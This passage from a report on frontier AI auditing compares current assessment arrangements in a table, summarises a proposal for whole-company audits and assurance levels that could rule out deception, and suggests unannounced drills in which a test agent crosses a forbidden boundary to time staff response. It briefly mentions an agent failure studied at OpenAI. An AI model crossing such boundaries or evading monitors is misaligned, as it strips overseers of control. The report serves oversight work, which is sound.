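The failures before Minot suggest judging an audit by whether it is unannounced, whether it tests the whole task, whether the auditor is independent, and whether the auditor watches actual practice. No current arrangement does well on all four.

| Assessment | Surprise | Whole task | Independence | Actual practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of single models | No | Model only | Varies; OpenAI had to approve METR's June post | No |
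| METR's reviews of risk reports | No | No | Fairly good; METR published its disagreements | Little |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | No | Studied a real failure, but only one week of it | Limited by the agreed questions | Agents' behavior, not staff's |
| METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic | No, but hard to rehearse for | No | Fairly good, apart from redactions | Research speed, not safety routines |
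| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | No | Partly, if METR tests the monitors again | Weak on access, since OpenAI decides | Some training and monitoring records |
| Safety index | No | No | Good | Only as companies describe it |
| SB 53 and the EU code | Incidents and complaints come unplanned | No | Legal duties, but companies report on themselves | Yes, where something goes wrong or someone complains |

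*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors examine the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions and uses AI internally, with access to governance records and staff interviews. Audit conclusions would expire when the conditions behind them changed. The proposal combines periodic reviews of safety culture with automated monitoring of things that change quickly, which would give a company less opportunity to prepare for a known review date.

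Brundage and colleagues also define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest they can rule out significant deception. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the first level. They want the leading developers to reach the second soon, and say that nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two. To keep auditors honest, they suggest waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and a body that would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

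Several of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work and influence if companies followed the paper's advice. Stephen Casper, another contributor, is also an author of the Belfer Center's study and was a lead writer of the 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international report on safety research. In that report, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) conclude that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to adopt them. The agreement among these sources is therefore less independent than it seems. The report's conclusion still fits some incidents of 2026, such as the open connection at Irregular.

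An easier reform would be an unannounced drill. An embedded evaluator could tell only one or two executives, have a harmless test agent cross a forbidden boundary on an ordinary weekday, and time how long staff took to notice and stop it. At OpenAI, the evaluator could compare the result with the company's new 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alert.

An evaluator could run the drill only a few times a year, because it would interrupt expensive work and too many false alarms could teach staff to ignore real ones. In one exercise, it would test the monitors, the people reading the alerts and their authority to stop a run. Repeating it under the same conditions would also show whether the response was getting slower.
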